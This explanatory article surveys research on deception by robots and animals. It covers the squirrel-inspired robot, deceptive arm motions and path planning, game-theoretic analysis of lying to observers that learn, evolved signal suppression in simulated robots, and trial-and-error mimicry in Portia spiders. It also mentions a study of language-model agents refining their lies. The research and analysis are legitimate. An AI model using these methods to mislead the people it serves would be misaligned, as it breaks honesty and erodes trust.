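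Wagner suggests that, besides watching someone else lie, a robot might work out from a game's structure that lying is possible, or apply its experience of lying in one game to another. He was still developing methods for using experience from similar games when he wrote the chapter.

Other groups still mostly start from known strategies. *Using Markov Decision Process to Model Deception* (2019) takes types of deceptive motion that earlier researchers designed and develops an algorithm for using them on people over repeated encounters with a simulated robot. In the hide-and-seek game of *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), the seeker knows every strategy the hider might follow and has to infer from its camera which one the hider is using. If the hider invented a route outside that set, the seeker would not consider the correct explanation.

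## How long does a hand-written deception keep working?

Wagner and Arkin's results cover the first use of a deception. Roboticists have since written more elaborate deceptions, based on animal behaviour or on models of how people guess a goal, and have mostly tested these on first encounters too. Two groups let people meet a deceiving robot repeatedly, and simple probability explains much of what they found.

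### Visits to empty food stores

In *Robot Deception and Squirrel Behavior* (2014), Shim and Arkin give the full rules of the squirrel-inspired robot that Arkin outlined two years earlier. Tree squirrels check on their stored food, but when a possible thief is nearby, they visit empty stores instead. The robot does the same. When it is alone, it patrols its true stores, favouring those with more items, and waits one second for each item. If its camera detects the orange marking of a competitor, it drives to randomly chosen empty sites and waits there. It returns to the true stores once the competitor is out of sight.

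The competitor wanders until it sees the squirrel robot. If the squirrel robot stays in one place for longer than a set time (three seconds in the tests with physical robots), the competitor goes there to look for food. Because waiting is a cue to food at a true store, it is a false signal at an empty one.

Shim and Arkin ran 30 simulations with the deception and 30 without it. The competitor took an average of 10.4 minutes to start stealing when the robot deceived it and 7.69 minutes when it didn't. The deception delayed the theft by about 35%, a statistically significant difference, but did not prevent it.

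The trials with physical robots used two true stores and three empty sites, with five runs with deception and five without it for each time limit. Within three minutes, the competitor found a true store in two of the five runs with deception and in all five without it. Within five minutes, it found one in every run, with or without deception. Five runs are too few to be confident about the delay, since a gap as large as the one at three minutes would occur by chance about one time in six.

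The competitor was also easy to deceive. After finding an empty site, it resumed wandering and could be fooled by the same site again. If it had remembered the empty sites, it would have eliminated all three after three failed raids. A cleverer competitor could have watched from hiding, because the robot deceived only when it detected a rival.

Arkin told IEEE Spectrum that a robot guarding ammunition or supplies could use such a deception for "buying time until reinforcements are able to arrive". For that purpose, the deception only has to work until help arrives.

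### Motions computed from an observer's guess

The squirrel robot has a single trick, which its designers took from an animal. *Deceptive robot motion* (Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa, 2015) describes a program that computes false signals from a model of the person it is trying to deceive. A robot arm reaches for one of two bottles while a person tries to guess which one it will take.

The model assumes that people expect efficient movement. A goal therefore looks more likely the more the motion so far has reduced the cost of reaching it:

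P(G | motion so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(V(S, G) − V(Q, G))

Here S is the starting position, Q is the current position, and V is the lowest cost of getting from a position to the goal G. P(G) is the probability of the goal before the robot moves. Suppose both bottles are equally likely at first and reaching either one has a cost of 5. The arm then moves, which lowers the cost to 2 for the left bottle and 4 for the right. The cost has fallen by 3 for the left bottle and by 1 for the right, so the observer should give the left bottle a probability of e³/(e³ + e¹), or 0.88.

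To deceive, the program searches for the motion that keeps the probability of the real goal as low as possible throughout the reach. It starts with a direct, predictable reach and bends it step by step, which takes less than a second for the arm. By changing what the program optimises, Dragan and colleagues produced three strategies:

- **Exaggerating** makes a decoy goal look as likely as possible, so the hand swings towards the wrong bottle.
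- **Switching** points to one goal and then the other, several times.
- **Ambiguous** motion keeps both goals about equally likely until late in the reach.

Six novices had used all three when the researchers asked them to draw deceptive paths for a simple on-screen robot. Exaggeration accounted for 67% of the paths. This may be because, in the model, exaggeration can make an observer confident in the wrong goal, while ambiguity only leaves the observer unsure.

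The model's predictions held in single encounters. In a study of 313 people, each of whom saw one clip of the on-screen robot, exaggeration fooled the most people, followed by ambiguity and then switching. Another 120 people judged clips of the physical arm, and its exaggerated reach misled them significantly more than a direct reach. Several explained their mistake with reasoning close to the model's, saying the arm's path would have been inefficient for reaching the other bottle.

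Being fooled does not always make people suspicious. Twelve people played a game in which they had to grab the bottle that a robot arm was reaching for. After a deceptive reach, seven thought the robot had deceived them intentionally. Of the other five, three attributed the strange movement to the arm's mechanics. Someone who mistakes deception for clumsiness has less reason to change their behaviour, so deceptions that look accidental may keep working longer. However, the group was very small, and each person saw only one deceptive reach.

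### Where a path gives itself away

In *Deceptive Path-Planning* (2017), Peta Masters and Sebastian Sardina worked out how close an agent can get to its destination before an observer can tell where it is going. Their example is a convoy taking an important passenger to one of five places, while an enemy waits to learn where to send an assassin.

Their observer works much like the one in the arm experiments. For each destination, it compares the cost of the best route from the convoy's current position with the cost of the best route from the start. A step is deceptive if at least one other destination looks at least as likely as the real one. Every path therefore has a *last deceptive point*, after which the real destination always looks most likely.

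Masters and Sardina derive a limit on how late this point can come. Let a be the distance from the start to the real destination, b the distance from the start to a decoy, and c the distance between the two destinations. Consider a position on the best route between them, at distance β from the real destination and c − β from the decoy. The two look equally likely when β − a = (c − β) − b, which gives:

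β = (a + c − b) / 2

Inside this radius, the real destination always looks more likely than the decoy. If both destinations are 10 km from the start and 6 km apart, the radius β is 3 km, so no route can hide the convoy's destination from this observer during the last 3 km. With several decoys, the smallest radius applies.

The layout can matter more than the planner's skill. If the real destination lies on the best route to a decoy, then b = a + c and β is zero, so the deception can last until the convoy stops. If the decoy lies on the best route to the real destination, β equals c, and the convoy reveals its destination as soon as it passes the decoy.

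Masters and Sardina tested four planning strategies on 50 problems, using maps from video games with three decoys added to each. Two strategies produced paths that were deceptive at every point tested outside the radius. With one, the path went to a decoy first, which made it 74% longer than the shortest route on average. With the other, the path was the shortest one found that avoided every position where the real destination would look most likely, and it was only 15% longer. The shortest routes were deceptive in 78% of problems early on, but only 12% just before the radius.

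The perfect scores show that the planner did what its designers intended, but not that it would fool people, because the observer in the test used the same kind of cost comparison as the planner. Masters and Sardina point out that a person who sees the convoy reach a decoy and keep going will know at once that it was a decoy. Their automated observer does not rule the decoy out, because it uses only the convoy's current position.

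They also assume that the observer does not expect deception, which they consider reasonable for a first encounter. An observer that had learned the planner's rule could compute the deceptive path for each possible destination and see which one matched the convoy's route.

### When the mark has seen the trick before

Suppose a robot hides in each of three places equally often and leaves a sign pointing to one of them. The sign is true with probability t. When it is false, it is equally likely to point to either wrong place.

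A trusting mark searches wherever the sign points, so it finds the robot with probability t. A mark that knows t can instead search one of the other two places, which each contain the robot with probability (1 − t)/2. It picks the better option, so its probability of finding the robot is the larger of t and (1 − t)/2.

| How often the sign is true | Found by a trusting mark | Found by a mark that knows t |
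|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 50% |
| One time in five | 20% | 40% |
| One time in three | 33% | 33% |
| Half the time | 50% | 50% |
| Always | 100% | 100% |

With no sign, either mark would find the robot one time in three. If the robot always lies, a trusting mark never finds it, but an informed mark finds it more often than with no sign, because each lie rules out a hiding place. The informed mark does worst when t is 1/3, because the sign then points to each place equally often wherever the robot is, and so contains no information. Masters and Sardina cite a related point from João Hespanha's game-theoretic work on deception, that an observer who doesn't know what to believe has to decide as if it had observed nothing.

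A robot that can't tell the two kinds of mark apart has to consider how common each is. If a share q of marks is trusting and t is no more than 1/3, the overall chance of discovery is:

q × t + (1 − q) × (1 − t)/2

The robot should always lie if more than a third of marks trust the sign, and tell the truth one time in three if fewer do. Making the sign true slightly more often increases discoveries by trusting marks in proportion to their share, q, and reduces discoveries by informed marks in proportion to (1 − q)/2, so the effects cancel when q is 1/3. If 60% of marks are trusting, always lying limits discoveries to 20%. If only 20% are trusting, always lying leads to discovery 40% of the time, compared with 33% when the sign is true one time in three. The trusting share can fall because individual marks learn or because trusting marks leave fewer descendants.

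The same calculation shows how long lying to a single mark remains worthwhile. Suppose the mark trusts the sign for k encounters and then realises that it is always false. Over N encounters, always lying leads to (N − k)/2 discoveries on average, while leaving no sign leads to N/3. Lying is better only if N is less than 3k, which means fewer than 12 encounters if the mark catches on after four. The robot could do better by lying four times and then making its sign uninformative, but it would have to know when the mark had caught on.

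How soon that happens depends partly on the mark's earlier experience. A mark that simply counts true and false signs should keep following them as long as at least a third have been true. After ten true signs, it could see up to 20 false ones before it had reason to search elsewhere. A mostly honest robot can therefore keep deceiving the mark for much longer than one that has lied from the start.

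Exposure also matters less when there are more hiding places. If a robot always lies and the mark knows it, the mark finds the robot with probability 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of places, compared with 1/n if there is no sign. Exposure therefore raises the risk of being found from 10% to about 11% with ten places, but from 50% to 100% with two.

Dragan and colleagues tested this last case in their final study, in which 51 people each watched the on-screen robot make six motions. They saw half of each motion, guessed which of two goals the robot was heading for, and then watched the rest. One group saw only exaggerated motions and another only ambiguous ones. For the third group, the robot exaggerated towards the decoy in the first round and then mixed lies with motions that clearly showed the real goal. The researchers based this mixture on a game like the one above, where the best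 strategy with two goals and an informed mark is to lie half the time.

Exaggeration fooled everyone in the first round, while ambiguous motion fooled about 40%. By the sixth round, ambiguous motion was significantly more effective than exaggeration. Over all six rounds, the two did not differ significantly. The mixed strategy produced significantly more wrong guesses than either.

The mixed strategy did well because people kept trusting the robot. Before the last round, they had seen three lies and two honest motions, so someone who only counted should have started choosing the other goal. People still tended to choose the goal its motion suggested, perhaps because they had expected honest movement to begin with. Dragan and colleagues expected this advantage to disappear over many more rounds.

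### Changing the order of the tricks

The mixed strategy showed everyone the same sequence of motions, so a person seeing it a second time could remember the answers. Ayub, Morales and Banerjee (2019), in *An Adaptive Markov Process for Robot Deception*, wanted a robot that could keep deceiving people who had already seen all of its tricks. They gave their simulated robot seven kinds of path towards one of two targets. One was direct, and the others were exaggerating, switching and ambiguous paths, each with a second version in which the robot turned to the other target at the last moment.

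Only the choice of type is adaptive. Each of the four main types starts with a probability of 1/4. After the robot uses a type, the algorithm transfers part of that type's probability to less-used types. If the first three rounds use three different types, the fourth type has a 5/8 chance of coming next, and the others have 1/8 each. Once all four have appeared, the probabilities return to 1/4.

Ayub and colleagues compared this algorithm with one that always chose among the four types with equal probability. Thirty people faced each version for 20 rounds and made predictions throughout each motion. The two versions did not differ significantly in the first four rounds, but from the fifth round on, people made significantly more errors with the adaptive algorithm. A second measure showed that they were also more confused in all of those later rounds except the last.

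The adaptive algorithm's average error stayed between 0.47 and 0.57 for all 20 rounds, and was significantly above 0.5, the reference value for two targets, only in the first. The robot therefore kept people from learning to predict it, but after the first round there was no clear evidence that it misled them more than having no information would. The two-place calculation predicts this result for a good strategy against an informed mark. The participants were informed, since all of those who met the adaptive robot thought its movements were intentional, and they rated their trust in it at 2.2 out of 7 on average.

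The algorithm adapts to the robot's own past choices, not to the person's guesses, so it never learns which tricks work on which people. It also makes the next type easier to predict than random choice would. Someone who kept track could know that one type had a 5/8 chance of coming next and might use this to interpret the start of the path. The experiment suggests that people didn't do this successfully within 20 rounds, but a machine could easily keep count.

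Ayub and colleagues justify their algorithm partly with entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In a simulation of 100 rounds, random choice used some types more than others, so its entropy was below the maximum. But this entropy measures how evenly the types appeared over the whole run, and each type still had a 1/4 chance in every round. The better explanation for the result may be that people recognise a trick more easily when it comes up twice in quick succession, which the adaptive algorithm makes less likely.

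More recent experiments have added little evidence about repeated meetings. *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025) gave a robot a fixed set of playful tricks for handing something to a person, but each participant experienced only one deceptive handover and one non-deceptive one. The researchers warn that repetition could reduce the novelty or damage trust more severely. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of an observer that can learn and connects it with reinforcement learning. Other researchers had already used paths learned from reward, including Liu, Yang and colleagues in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021).

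### What a designer can check in advance

When a designer writes the signals by hand, people can examine the deception before it is used. The squirrel robot's behaviour fits in a diagram of states and the events that switch the robot between them. The diagram shows that the robot starts deceiving only when it detects a competitor, and that its only false signal is a visit to an empty site. It also shows that the robot identifies competitors by their orange marking, which is a weakness because another orange object could send it away from the food it is supposed to guard.

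A short list is also practical to test in full. Ayub and colleagues' robot has seven kinds of path and two targets, which makes 14 basic cases, and an experimenter could show each of them to people before using the robot. This would measure how reliable each path is on first use, but not how people respond to sequences of paths.

When a program computes its deceptions from a model, there may be no complete list of them to read, but a designer can still examine the model and what the program optimises. With Masters and Sardina's formula, a designer can also calculate in advance, from only three distances for each decoy, the radius within which the robot can no longer hide its destination from the assumed observer. Dragan and colleagues point out that a robot that can calculate how misleading a motion is can also avoid deceiving people by accident.

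These checks are reliable only if their assumptions about the mark are correct. The radius may be wrong for an observer who has seen the planner at work or has other information about the destination. In the hiding game, however, if the sign is true one time in three, the mark has a one-in-three chance of finding the robot wherever it searches, regardless of what it believes about the sign.

An enemy who gets hold of a written rule can also inspect it and use what it reveals. Someone who reads the squirrel robot's diagram learns to watch from out of sight, and someone who learns that a hider always lies can rule out one place in three. Learning that the hider's sign is true one time in three doesn't help an enemy at all. A designer who expects the rule to leak could choose that rate, but would give up the chance of doing better against opponents who trust the sign.

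## Can deceptive signals evolve without a designer?

In every deception described so far, a person decided what would count as a false signal. A group of roboticists and biologists at Lausanne instead gave simulated robots a blue light without assigning it a meaning. They copied the control settings of the most successful robots, with random changes, into the next generation, and repeated this 500 times. In some populations, the robots came to use their lights in a way that concealed food from rivals. The group first called this deception, but its later analysis suggests that the robots were mostly withholding information.

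### A light with no assigned meaning

In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) placed colonies of ten robots at random positions in a square arena three metres wide, with a food source and a poison source that both glowed red. A robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the paper disc underneath, which was grey for food and black for poison. For every 50 milliseconds on a disc, it gained a point if the disc was food and lost one if it was poison. Each colony had ten one-minute trials. Only eight robots could fit around the food, and they sometimes pushed each other away, so a robot that attracted others risked losing its place.

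Each robot had a ring that could glow blue without penalty, and a camera that could see blue and red. A small neural network with ten inputs and three outputs set the speed of the robot's two tracks and switched the light on or off. Each of the 30 connections had a weight between −1 and 1. To control the light, the network multiplied each input by its weight and switched the light on if the total was above zero. A strongly negative weight between the food sensor and the light would therefore tend to switch the light off at the food. Later papers list an eleventh, constant input, which makes 33 weights.

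All weights started at random values. In every generation, the researchers tested 1,000 robots in 100 colonies and used the best 20% as parents. They sometimes recombined two parents' weights, and each of the 240 bits that encoded a robot's weights had a 1% chance of mutating. A robot's weights did not change during its life. After 500 generations, the researchers put evolved networks into real robots, which behaved like the simulated ones.

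The designers supplied the channel, the score and the crowding that set the robots' interests against each other. They did not give the light a meaning, as the results of one treatment confirm. In 12 of its 20 independent populations, the robots lit up near the food and approached blue light. In the other eight, they lit up near the poison, and in seven of those they avoided blue light. Signalling food worked better, but no population in this treatment switched systems in the last 200 generations. A robot that changed only its signal or only its response would no longer have matched the rest of its population.

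### Relatedness and the level of selection

Floreano and colleagues tested colonies of either ten clones or ten unrelated robots. As parents of the next generation, they selected either the best individual robots or all the robots from the best colonies. They ran 20 populations for each of the four combinations, plus controls in which the lights did not work.

| Colony | Best individuals selected | Best colonies selected |
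|---|---|---|
| Clones | Lights helped the colony | Lights helped the colony |
| Unrelated robots | Lights harmed the colony | Lights helped the colony |

Hamilton's rule explains why relatedness matters. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) gives the rule as rb − c > 0. A helpful behaviour spreads if its benefit to the recipient, b, multiplied by the relatedness of helper and recipient, r, exceeds its cost to the helper, c. Suppose a robot that lights up at the food loses 30 points and another robot gains 50. Among clones (r = 1), rb − c is 50 − 30 = 20, so the behaviour spreads. Among unrelated robots (r = 0), it is −30, so robots that stay dark leave more descendants.

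Selecting whole colonies has a similar effect for a different reason. When a colony is selected, all its members become parents, so a robot gains nothing by feeding at the expense of the others. Honest lights therefore evolved even among unrelated robots, although the lights helped less.

The group later tested intermediate degrees of relatedness in *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2011). They defined relatedness as the chance that a robot receiving a signal was a clone of the sender. In a colony of eight with seven clones and one stranger, relatedness is 0.75, because 42 of the 56 possible sender-receiver pairs are clones. The researchers evolved 30 populations at each of five levels of relatedness. As relatedness rose, the light indicated the food more reliably and the robots fed better. When the researchers made the robots blind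 to blue, relatedness no longer had a significant effect on feeding, so the benefit must have come through the light. The pattern was similar when robots lost points for lighting up.

### Why the robots kept approaching the light

The one harmful combination was unrelated robots selected individually. In all 20 of these populations, robots tended to light up far from the food. Robots in 17 of the 20 were still attracted to the light, although one would expect them to evolve to ignore or avoid it.

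Floreano and colleagues proposed that the robots' attraction to blue light evolved before the deceptive signals. In the early generations, robots lit up at random. As they became better at finding food and staying there, more of them gathered around it, and the area became brighter. Blue light then indicated food, so robots that approached it did well. Lighting up away from the food could evolve afterwards, because it drew other robots away and reduced competition at the food.

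In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) tested the early part of this explanation by forcing robots to light up at random half of the time. From the third generation on, blue light was significantly stronger near the food than elsewhere, and from about the tenth, robots were significantly attracted to blue light. Randomly emitted light can therefore become a useful cue simply because robots gather near food.

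They then let the lights evolve and measured how much the light revealed. For each robot still looking for food, they ranked the four quarters of its camera view from brightest to darkest and recorded how often the food lay in each. If p₁ to p₄ are those proportions, the information is:

I = (H_max − H) / H_max, where H = −Σ p log p

H is the uncertainty about where the food is, and H_max is its value when all four proportions are 25%. I is 0 if the light gives no indication of the food's direction and 1 if the food is always in the quarter with the same brightness rank. The value of I peaked at 0.12 in generation 16. If the three darker quarters were equally likely to contain the food, this would mean the food was in the brightest quarter about 52% of the time.

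Information then fell until about generation 46. From generation 23 it was significantly lower than in the experiment with random lights, and after generation 52 the robots were less likely to light up near food than near poison or anywhere else. Attraction to the light kept rising until generation 36, 20 generations after information had peaked, and then declined until about generation 200. The response therefore lagged behind the signal, and robots kept approaching the light while it carried less and less information.

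Robots can hide where most of them are by lighting up less often near the food. Suppose eight robots are at the food and two are elsewhere. If all of them light up half the time, there are on average four lights at the food and one elsewhere. If only the robots at the food cut their rate to 12%, about the level that evolved, there is roughly one light in each area. The light at the food still gives some information because it always comes from the same place, but the lights no longer show where most of the robots are.

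### Hiding makes hiding less valuable

The information in the light never fell to zero, and robots remained slightly attracted to it until the end. Mitri and colleagues explain this by a feedback between signal and response. When the light is informative, others respond strongly, so a robot that lights up at the food quickly attracts competitors, and selection against lighting up is strong. As more robots stop lighting up there, the light becomes less informative, others respond less, and a robot that still lights up loses little. Eventually selection is so weak that mutation can produce robots that light up there as fast as selection removes them.

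A standard approximation from population genetics shows how much difference this makes. Let q be the share of robots that light up at the food, u the share of dark robots that mutation turns bright in each generation, and s the fraction by which lighting up reduces a robot's number of descendants. While q is small, mutation adds about u to the bright share and selection removes about s × q, so the two balance at:

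q = u / s

If the mutation rate u is 0.001 and s is always 0.1, the bright share q settles at 1%. If s is instead 0.1 × q, because others respond less when fewer robots reveal the food, q settles at √(0.001/0.1), or 10%, which is ten times as high.

The robots in the last ten generations varied a lot, as this explanation predicts. Of all the robots, 61.5% never lit up near the food, while 11.2% did so more than half the time. About a third avoided blue light, and another third were attracted to it more than twice as strongly as the average robot.

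The direct evidence for the feedback is weaker. Selection against lighting up at the food was stronger when robots responded more to the light, but the average correlation was only 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 populations. Mitri and colleagues also cut mutation and recombination rates to a hundredth of their earlier values from generation 250 on. The average rate of lighting up near food fell from 0.12 to 0.08, but neither the information in the light nor the attraction to it changed significantly. They attribute this lack of change to better foraging. Fewer harmful mutations meant that more robots were at the food, and a bigger crowd revealed the food's position even when its rate of lighting up was low.

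The averages may understate the change in most populations. With the lower mutation rate, the standard deviation across populations was 0.24, three times the mean. These figures would result if one or two populations lit up at the food almost constantly and the other 18 or 19 had nearly stopped. Mutation isn't the whole reason some information remained. Mitri's summary, *The evolution of communication in robots*, attributes the incomplete suppression to mutation, but the experiment supports this more clearly for the lights than for the information they carried.

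### False signals or withheld information?

A robot could reduce competition for food in two ways. It could send a false signal by lighting up away from the food to draw rivals there, or withhold a true one by going dark at the food. Either behavior can produce the pattern that Floreano and colleagues reported in 2007, more light away from the food than beside it, which they called a "deceptive signaling strategy". The 2009 paper describes robots in the same treatment as suppressing information.

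Mitri explicitly changes the interpretation in her thesis, *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies* (Mitri, 2009), writing that the "robots did not evolve to deceive each other" but concealed information by suppressing their signals. The chapter based on the 2007 paper also drops the word "deceptive" from its description of the result. The press did not keep this distinction, and Discover titled its article on the 2009 experiment *Robots evolve to deceive one another*.

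The measurements mostly support her later view. Robots at first lit up half the time everywhere, and the rate then fell, most of all near the food. The information index is also high for a light that is consistently false. If the food were always in the darkest quarter of the view, the index would be 1, just as if it were always in the brightest, because a rival could find the food by heading for the darkest quarter. A fall in the index therefore means the light became less informative, whereas a dependable lure would have raised the index. An uninformative light is also safer against an informed rival, as in the hiding game with false signs.

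Following the light did not seem to hurt individual robots much either. In Mitri's analysis, those with a slight attraction to blue scored highest, at 0.29 on a scale from −1 to 1, and those that ignored it did about as well. If the lights had been misleading rivals, the robots that ignored them should have scored higher than those that followed them.

But colonies with working lights did 4.7% worse than colonies without them, which looks like the result of robots being misled. Mitri attributes the loss to the 2.3% of robots with extreme reactions to blue, which scored only 0.01 on average. These robots account for about half of it, because lowering 2.3% of the scores from 0.29 to 0.01 reduces the average by about 2.2%. The rest might come from smaller errors by the other robots, including some caused by misleading lights.

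Some of the signals in the 2011 experiment may also have been false. Unrelated robots that could see blue fed less well than unrelated robots that evolved blind to it, and their lights were less reliable. Mitri and colleagues explain that the lights of the blind population remained an inadvertent cue, while selection reduced this cue in the population that could see it. This accounts for the difference in reliability, but it doesn't fully explain why seeing a weak cue should be worse than seeing none, unless some robots overreacted to it or some lights misled them. A more direct test would be to take robots from the last generation, blind half of them to blue, and compare how quickly the two halves find the food.

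Whether withholding counts as deception depends on the definition. Bond and Robinson's definition requires a false communication. A dark robot at the food communicates something false only if rivals treat darkness as a sign that there is no food, and robots attracted to light came close to doing that. Shim and Arkin would count withholding as deception by omission. The experiments are strong evidence that selection can produce concealment from random starting points, but much weaker evidence that it produced false communication.

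### How dependable the result is, and how far it extends

The behaviour is highly repeatable. In 2007, unrelated robots selected individually lit up mostly away from the food in all 20 populations. In 2011, with smaller colonies, their lights were unreliable in all 30. However, all of these experiments come from one group and use versions of the same arena. They also show how consistently selection produces the behaviour, but not how reliably the signals mislead rivals. Measuring that would require counting how often a robot's lighting up or staying dark made a rival miss the food.

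Studies with other organisms and programs support parts of the explanation. *Conflict of interest and signal interference* describes a selection experiment with bacteria that coordinate through chemical signals. Signalling partly broke down as relatedness fell. In the simulations of *Emergence of Swarming Behavior*, agents used energy to signal to each other while foraging. When the researchers made five agents silent, the silent type gradually took over the population. Silence saved these agents energy, whereas in the Lausanne experiment producing light took no energy and the only benefit of going dark was protecting the food.

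Outcomes can also depend on history. Simulations in *When honesty and cheating pay off* ended with honest signals, cheating or no signals, depending partly on the payoffs and the strategies present at the start. Wischmann, Floreano and Keller (2012), in *Historical contingency affects signaling strategies and competitive abilities*, found that chance events led separate robot populations to evolve different signalling systems. The populations with the more complex strategy foraged less efficiently but won when they competed against the others. Success against familiar partners is therefore a poor guide to success against strangers, and the concealing robots had only faced rivals from their own population.

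The signals evolved in only one task and through only one channel, a light that could be on or off. Mitri suggests trying chemical signals, which a robot could also use to mark its own path, and arenas with several food sources, where a moderately bright place might indicate food that isn't yet crowded. Either change could affect which information robots benefit from hiding.

Adaptation was also slow. Testing 100 colonies in ten one-minute trials takes 1,000 minutes of robot time per generation. The robots had clearly begun to go dark at the food by generation 52, after about 36 days of simulated activity, and all 500 generations took nearly a year. Wagner and Arkin's hider filled in its table of markers after 30 trips. Unlike the Lausanne robots, it had been programmed with what to do with that information, but it could also learn during its lifetime, whereas an individual Lausanne robot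 could never improve on its initial weights. *Evolving Deception*, a 2026 study of language-model agents, uses "evolution" for the process by which its agents refine their lies after failures, which is learning in the terms used here.

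## How do deceptive animals get their signals?

Unlike the Lausanne robots, an animal may be able to adjust a false signal while using it, or copy one from another species. The best-studied case is *Portia*, a genus of small jumping spiders from Africa, Asia and Australia that hunt other spiders in the prey's webs. *Portia* has some inborn signals and finds others by trial and error.

### Signals sent through silk

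Most web-building spiders see poorly and sense their surroundings mainly through the tension and movement of their threads. *Portia* has excellent eyesight, so it can watch its prey while sending vibrations through the web. Some resemble the struggles of a small trapped insect and bring the resident spider over to feed. Others keep the spider calm while *Portia* approaches (Jackson, 1995). Biologists call this *aggressive mimicry*, in which a predator imitates something harmless or attractive to its prey.

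*Portia* can move each of its eight legs and two palps (short, leg-like appendages beside the mouth) independently, and can vary the speed, strength and timing of each movement. Even if each could only pluck or stay still, there would be 1,023 possible combinations (2¹⁰ − 1). *Portia* needs this variety because it catches spiders from about a tenth to twice its own size, and the same vibration can mean different things to different species. The resident spider's sex, age, hunger and previous experience may also affect its response. To study the signals apart from the spider that makes them, Wilcox and Jackson (2002) recorded web vibrations and played them back with a magnet.

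When *Portia* detects cues from certain common prey, it starts with a preprogrammed signal, which it can produce without any experience of that prey. According to *Trial-and-Error Solving of a Confinement Problem* (2001), it often completes the hunt by trial and error. Against other prey, it uses trial and error from the start. *Spider Flexibly Chooses Aggressive Mimicry Signals for Different Prey* (Jackson and Wilcox, 1993) found that *Portia* first sends many different signals, then narrows them down according to the prey's reaction, which it can see, or feel through the web.

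In one of Jackson and Wilcox's laboratory trials, a *Portia* stepped onto the edge of a web about 12 cm from the resident and made various vibrations for about ten minutes. The resident then turned and moved a few millimetres closer, just after *Portia* had plucked slowly with its left palp for a second or two. Over the next eight minutes, *Portia* repeated the same plucking in 22 successive bouts and made no other signal. The resident usually came a few millimetres closer each time, until it was less than a body length away and *Portia* seized it.

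Those 22 bouts came about 22 seconds apart, so *Portia* could have tried about 27 signals in the first ten minutes. If only one of the 1,023 simple combinations had worked, a random search without repeats would have taken about three hours on average. So either many signals would have attracted this resident, or *Portia* tried the more promising ones first. The second possibility would mean that even its trial and error depends on inborn preferences, but we can't tell which is right from a single hunt.

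### An inborn signal for a dangerous prey

The clearest evidence for inborn signals comes from how *Portia* hunts spitting spiders, which can spit on an attacker from a distance. One species of spitting spider preys mainly on jumping spiders and lives at Los Baños, a lowland rainforest site in the Philippines, where the local *Portia* often eats it. *Predator–Prey Interactions Between Aggressive-Mimic Jumping Spiders (Salticidae) and Araneophagic Spitting Spiders* (Jackson, Li, Fijn and colleagues, 1998) compares how three species of *Portia*, and three populations of one of them, hunt this prey.

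Only the Los Baños spiders consistently plucked the web softly with their palps, and only they consistently combined signals with a detour and a final leap. They caught more spitting spiders and avoided the spit more effectively, apparently because of these tactics. All the hunters had grown up in the laboratory and had never met a spitting spider, so practice with this prey can't explain the differences between them. The differences probably come from selection on the local population.

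An inborn tactic can still depend on circumstances. Los Baños spiders usually approach a spitting spider from behind, out of its line of fire. When the spitting spider is carrying eggs, which makes it less dangerous, they sometimes take a faster, direct route. Spiders from Sagada, a highland pine forest in the Philippines where spitting spiders don't live, don't adjust their approach this way.

### Separating feedback from habit

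The 22 identical bouts suggest that *Portia* repeats what works, but that individual might have settled on palp plucking anyway. Researchers can tell these explanations apart by choosing at random which of two actions will succeed. *Arthropod Intelligence?*, a review by Cross, Carvell and colleagues (2020), describes how researchers did this with an escape problem that *Portia* is unlikely to meet in nature.

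The researchers put each spider on an island in a tray of water, surrounded by an atoll. The spider could swim the whole way to the atoll, or leap about halfway and swim the rest. A researcher made waves with a plastic scoop, helping the spider across if it chose the method that was set to succeed and pushing it back to the island if it chose the other. The researchers then recorded whether it used the same method on its next attempt.

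In the first such experiment, on the Australian species *Portia fimbriata*, spiders that reached the atoll usually repeated their method, and those pushed back usually switched. The outcome of the first attempt therefore affected the second. A fixed preference for one method would not explain this difference. If spiders leapt in 80% of attempts regardless of what happened before, those that had leapt first would leap again 80% of the time, whether or not they had reached the atoll.

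A later experiment tested two other *Portia* species and seven related species. Seven of the nine deceive other spiders with web signals found by trial and error, and all seven tended to repeat successful escapes and abandon failed ones. The researchers found no evidence of this in the other two, which are not known to practise aggressive mimicry. Cross and colleagues suggest that trial and error evolved for deceiving prey and also helps with unfamiliar problems. However, the comparison group had only two species, so some other difference between them and the mimics could explain the result.

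Deceptive species also differ in how much they search for a signal. In laboratory tests of web signalling, two species of the related genus *Brettus* relied on trial and error significantly more often than three species of *Cyrba*. The researchers had raised all the spiders under the same conditions for two or three generations, to minimise the effects of individual experience and the mothers' condition. Inherited differences between species can therefore affect how much they search for a signal, as well as which signal they use.

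The two Philippine populations allow a comparison between closer relatives. (Recent work calls these spiders *Portia occidentalis*, while older papers call them *Portia labiata*.) Los Baños has a much wider range of prey spiders than Sagada, and its *Portia* relies more on trial and error when signalling. In *Geographic Variation in a Spider's Ability to Solve a Confinement Problem*, Los Baños spiders solved the island problem significantly more often than Sagada spiders, both when the test rewarded a correct choice and when it punished a wrong one. In a second experiment, the first choice always failed and the spiders had repeated chances to respond. Sagada spiders still made little use of trial and error, so their poor result in the first experiment wasn't simply due to having too few attempts.

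A more varied diet may have favoured more trial and error at Los Baños. But a lowland rainforest differs from a highland pine forest in many ways besides its spiders, and we can't tell from two populations which difference mattered. The Los Baños spiders also have the special tactics for spitting spiders, so a population can evidently evolve both more trial and error and a better inborn response to one prey.

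### Does *Portia* remember what worked?

Jackson and Wilcox concluded that *Portia*'s signalling appears to involve "at least a limited form of learning". The spider does find a signal through experience, and it uses that signal because of how the prey responds. But it could do this by following a fixed rule: if the prey comes closer, repeat the last signal, and if not, try another. To follow this rule, the spider has to remember one signal and its effect briefly, but it doesn't have to retain anything about that kind of prey after the hunt.

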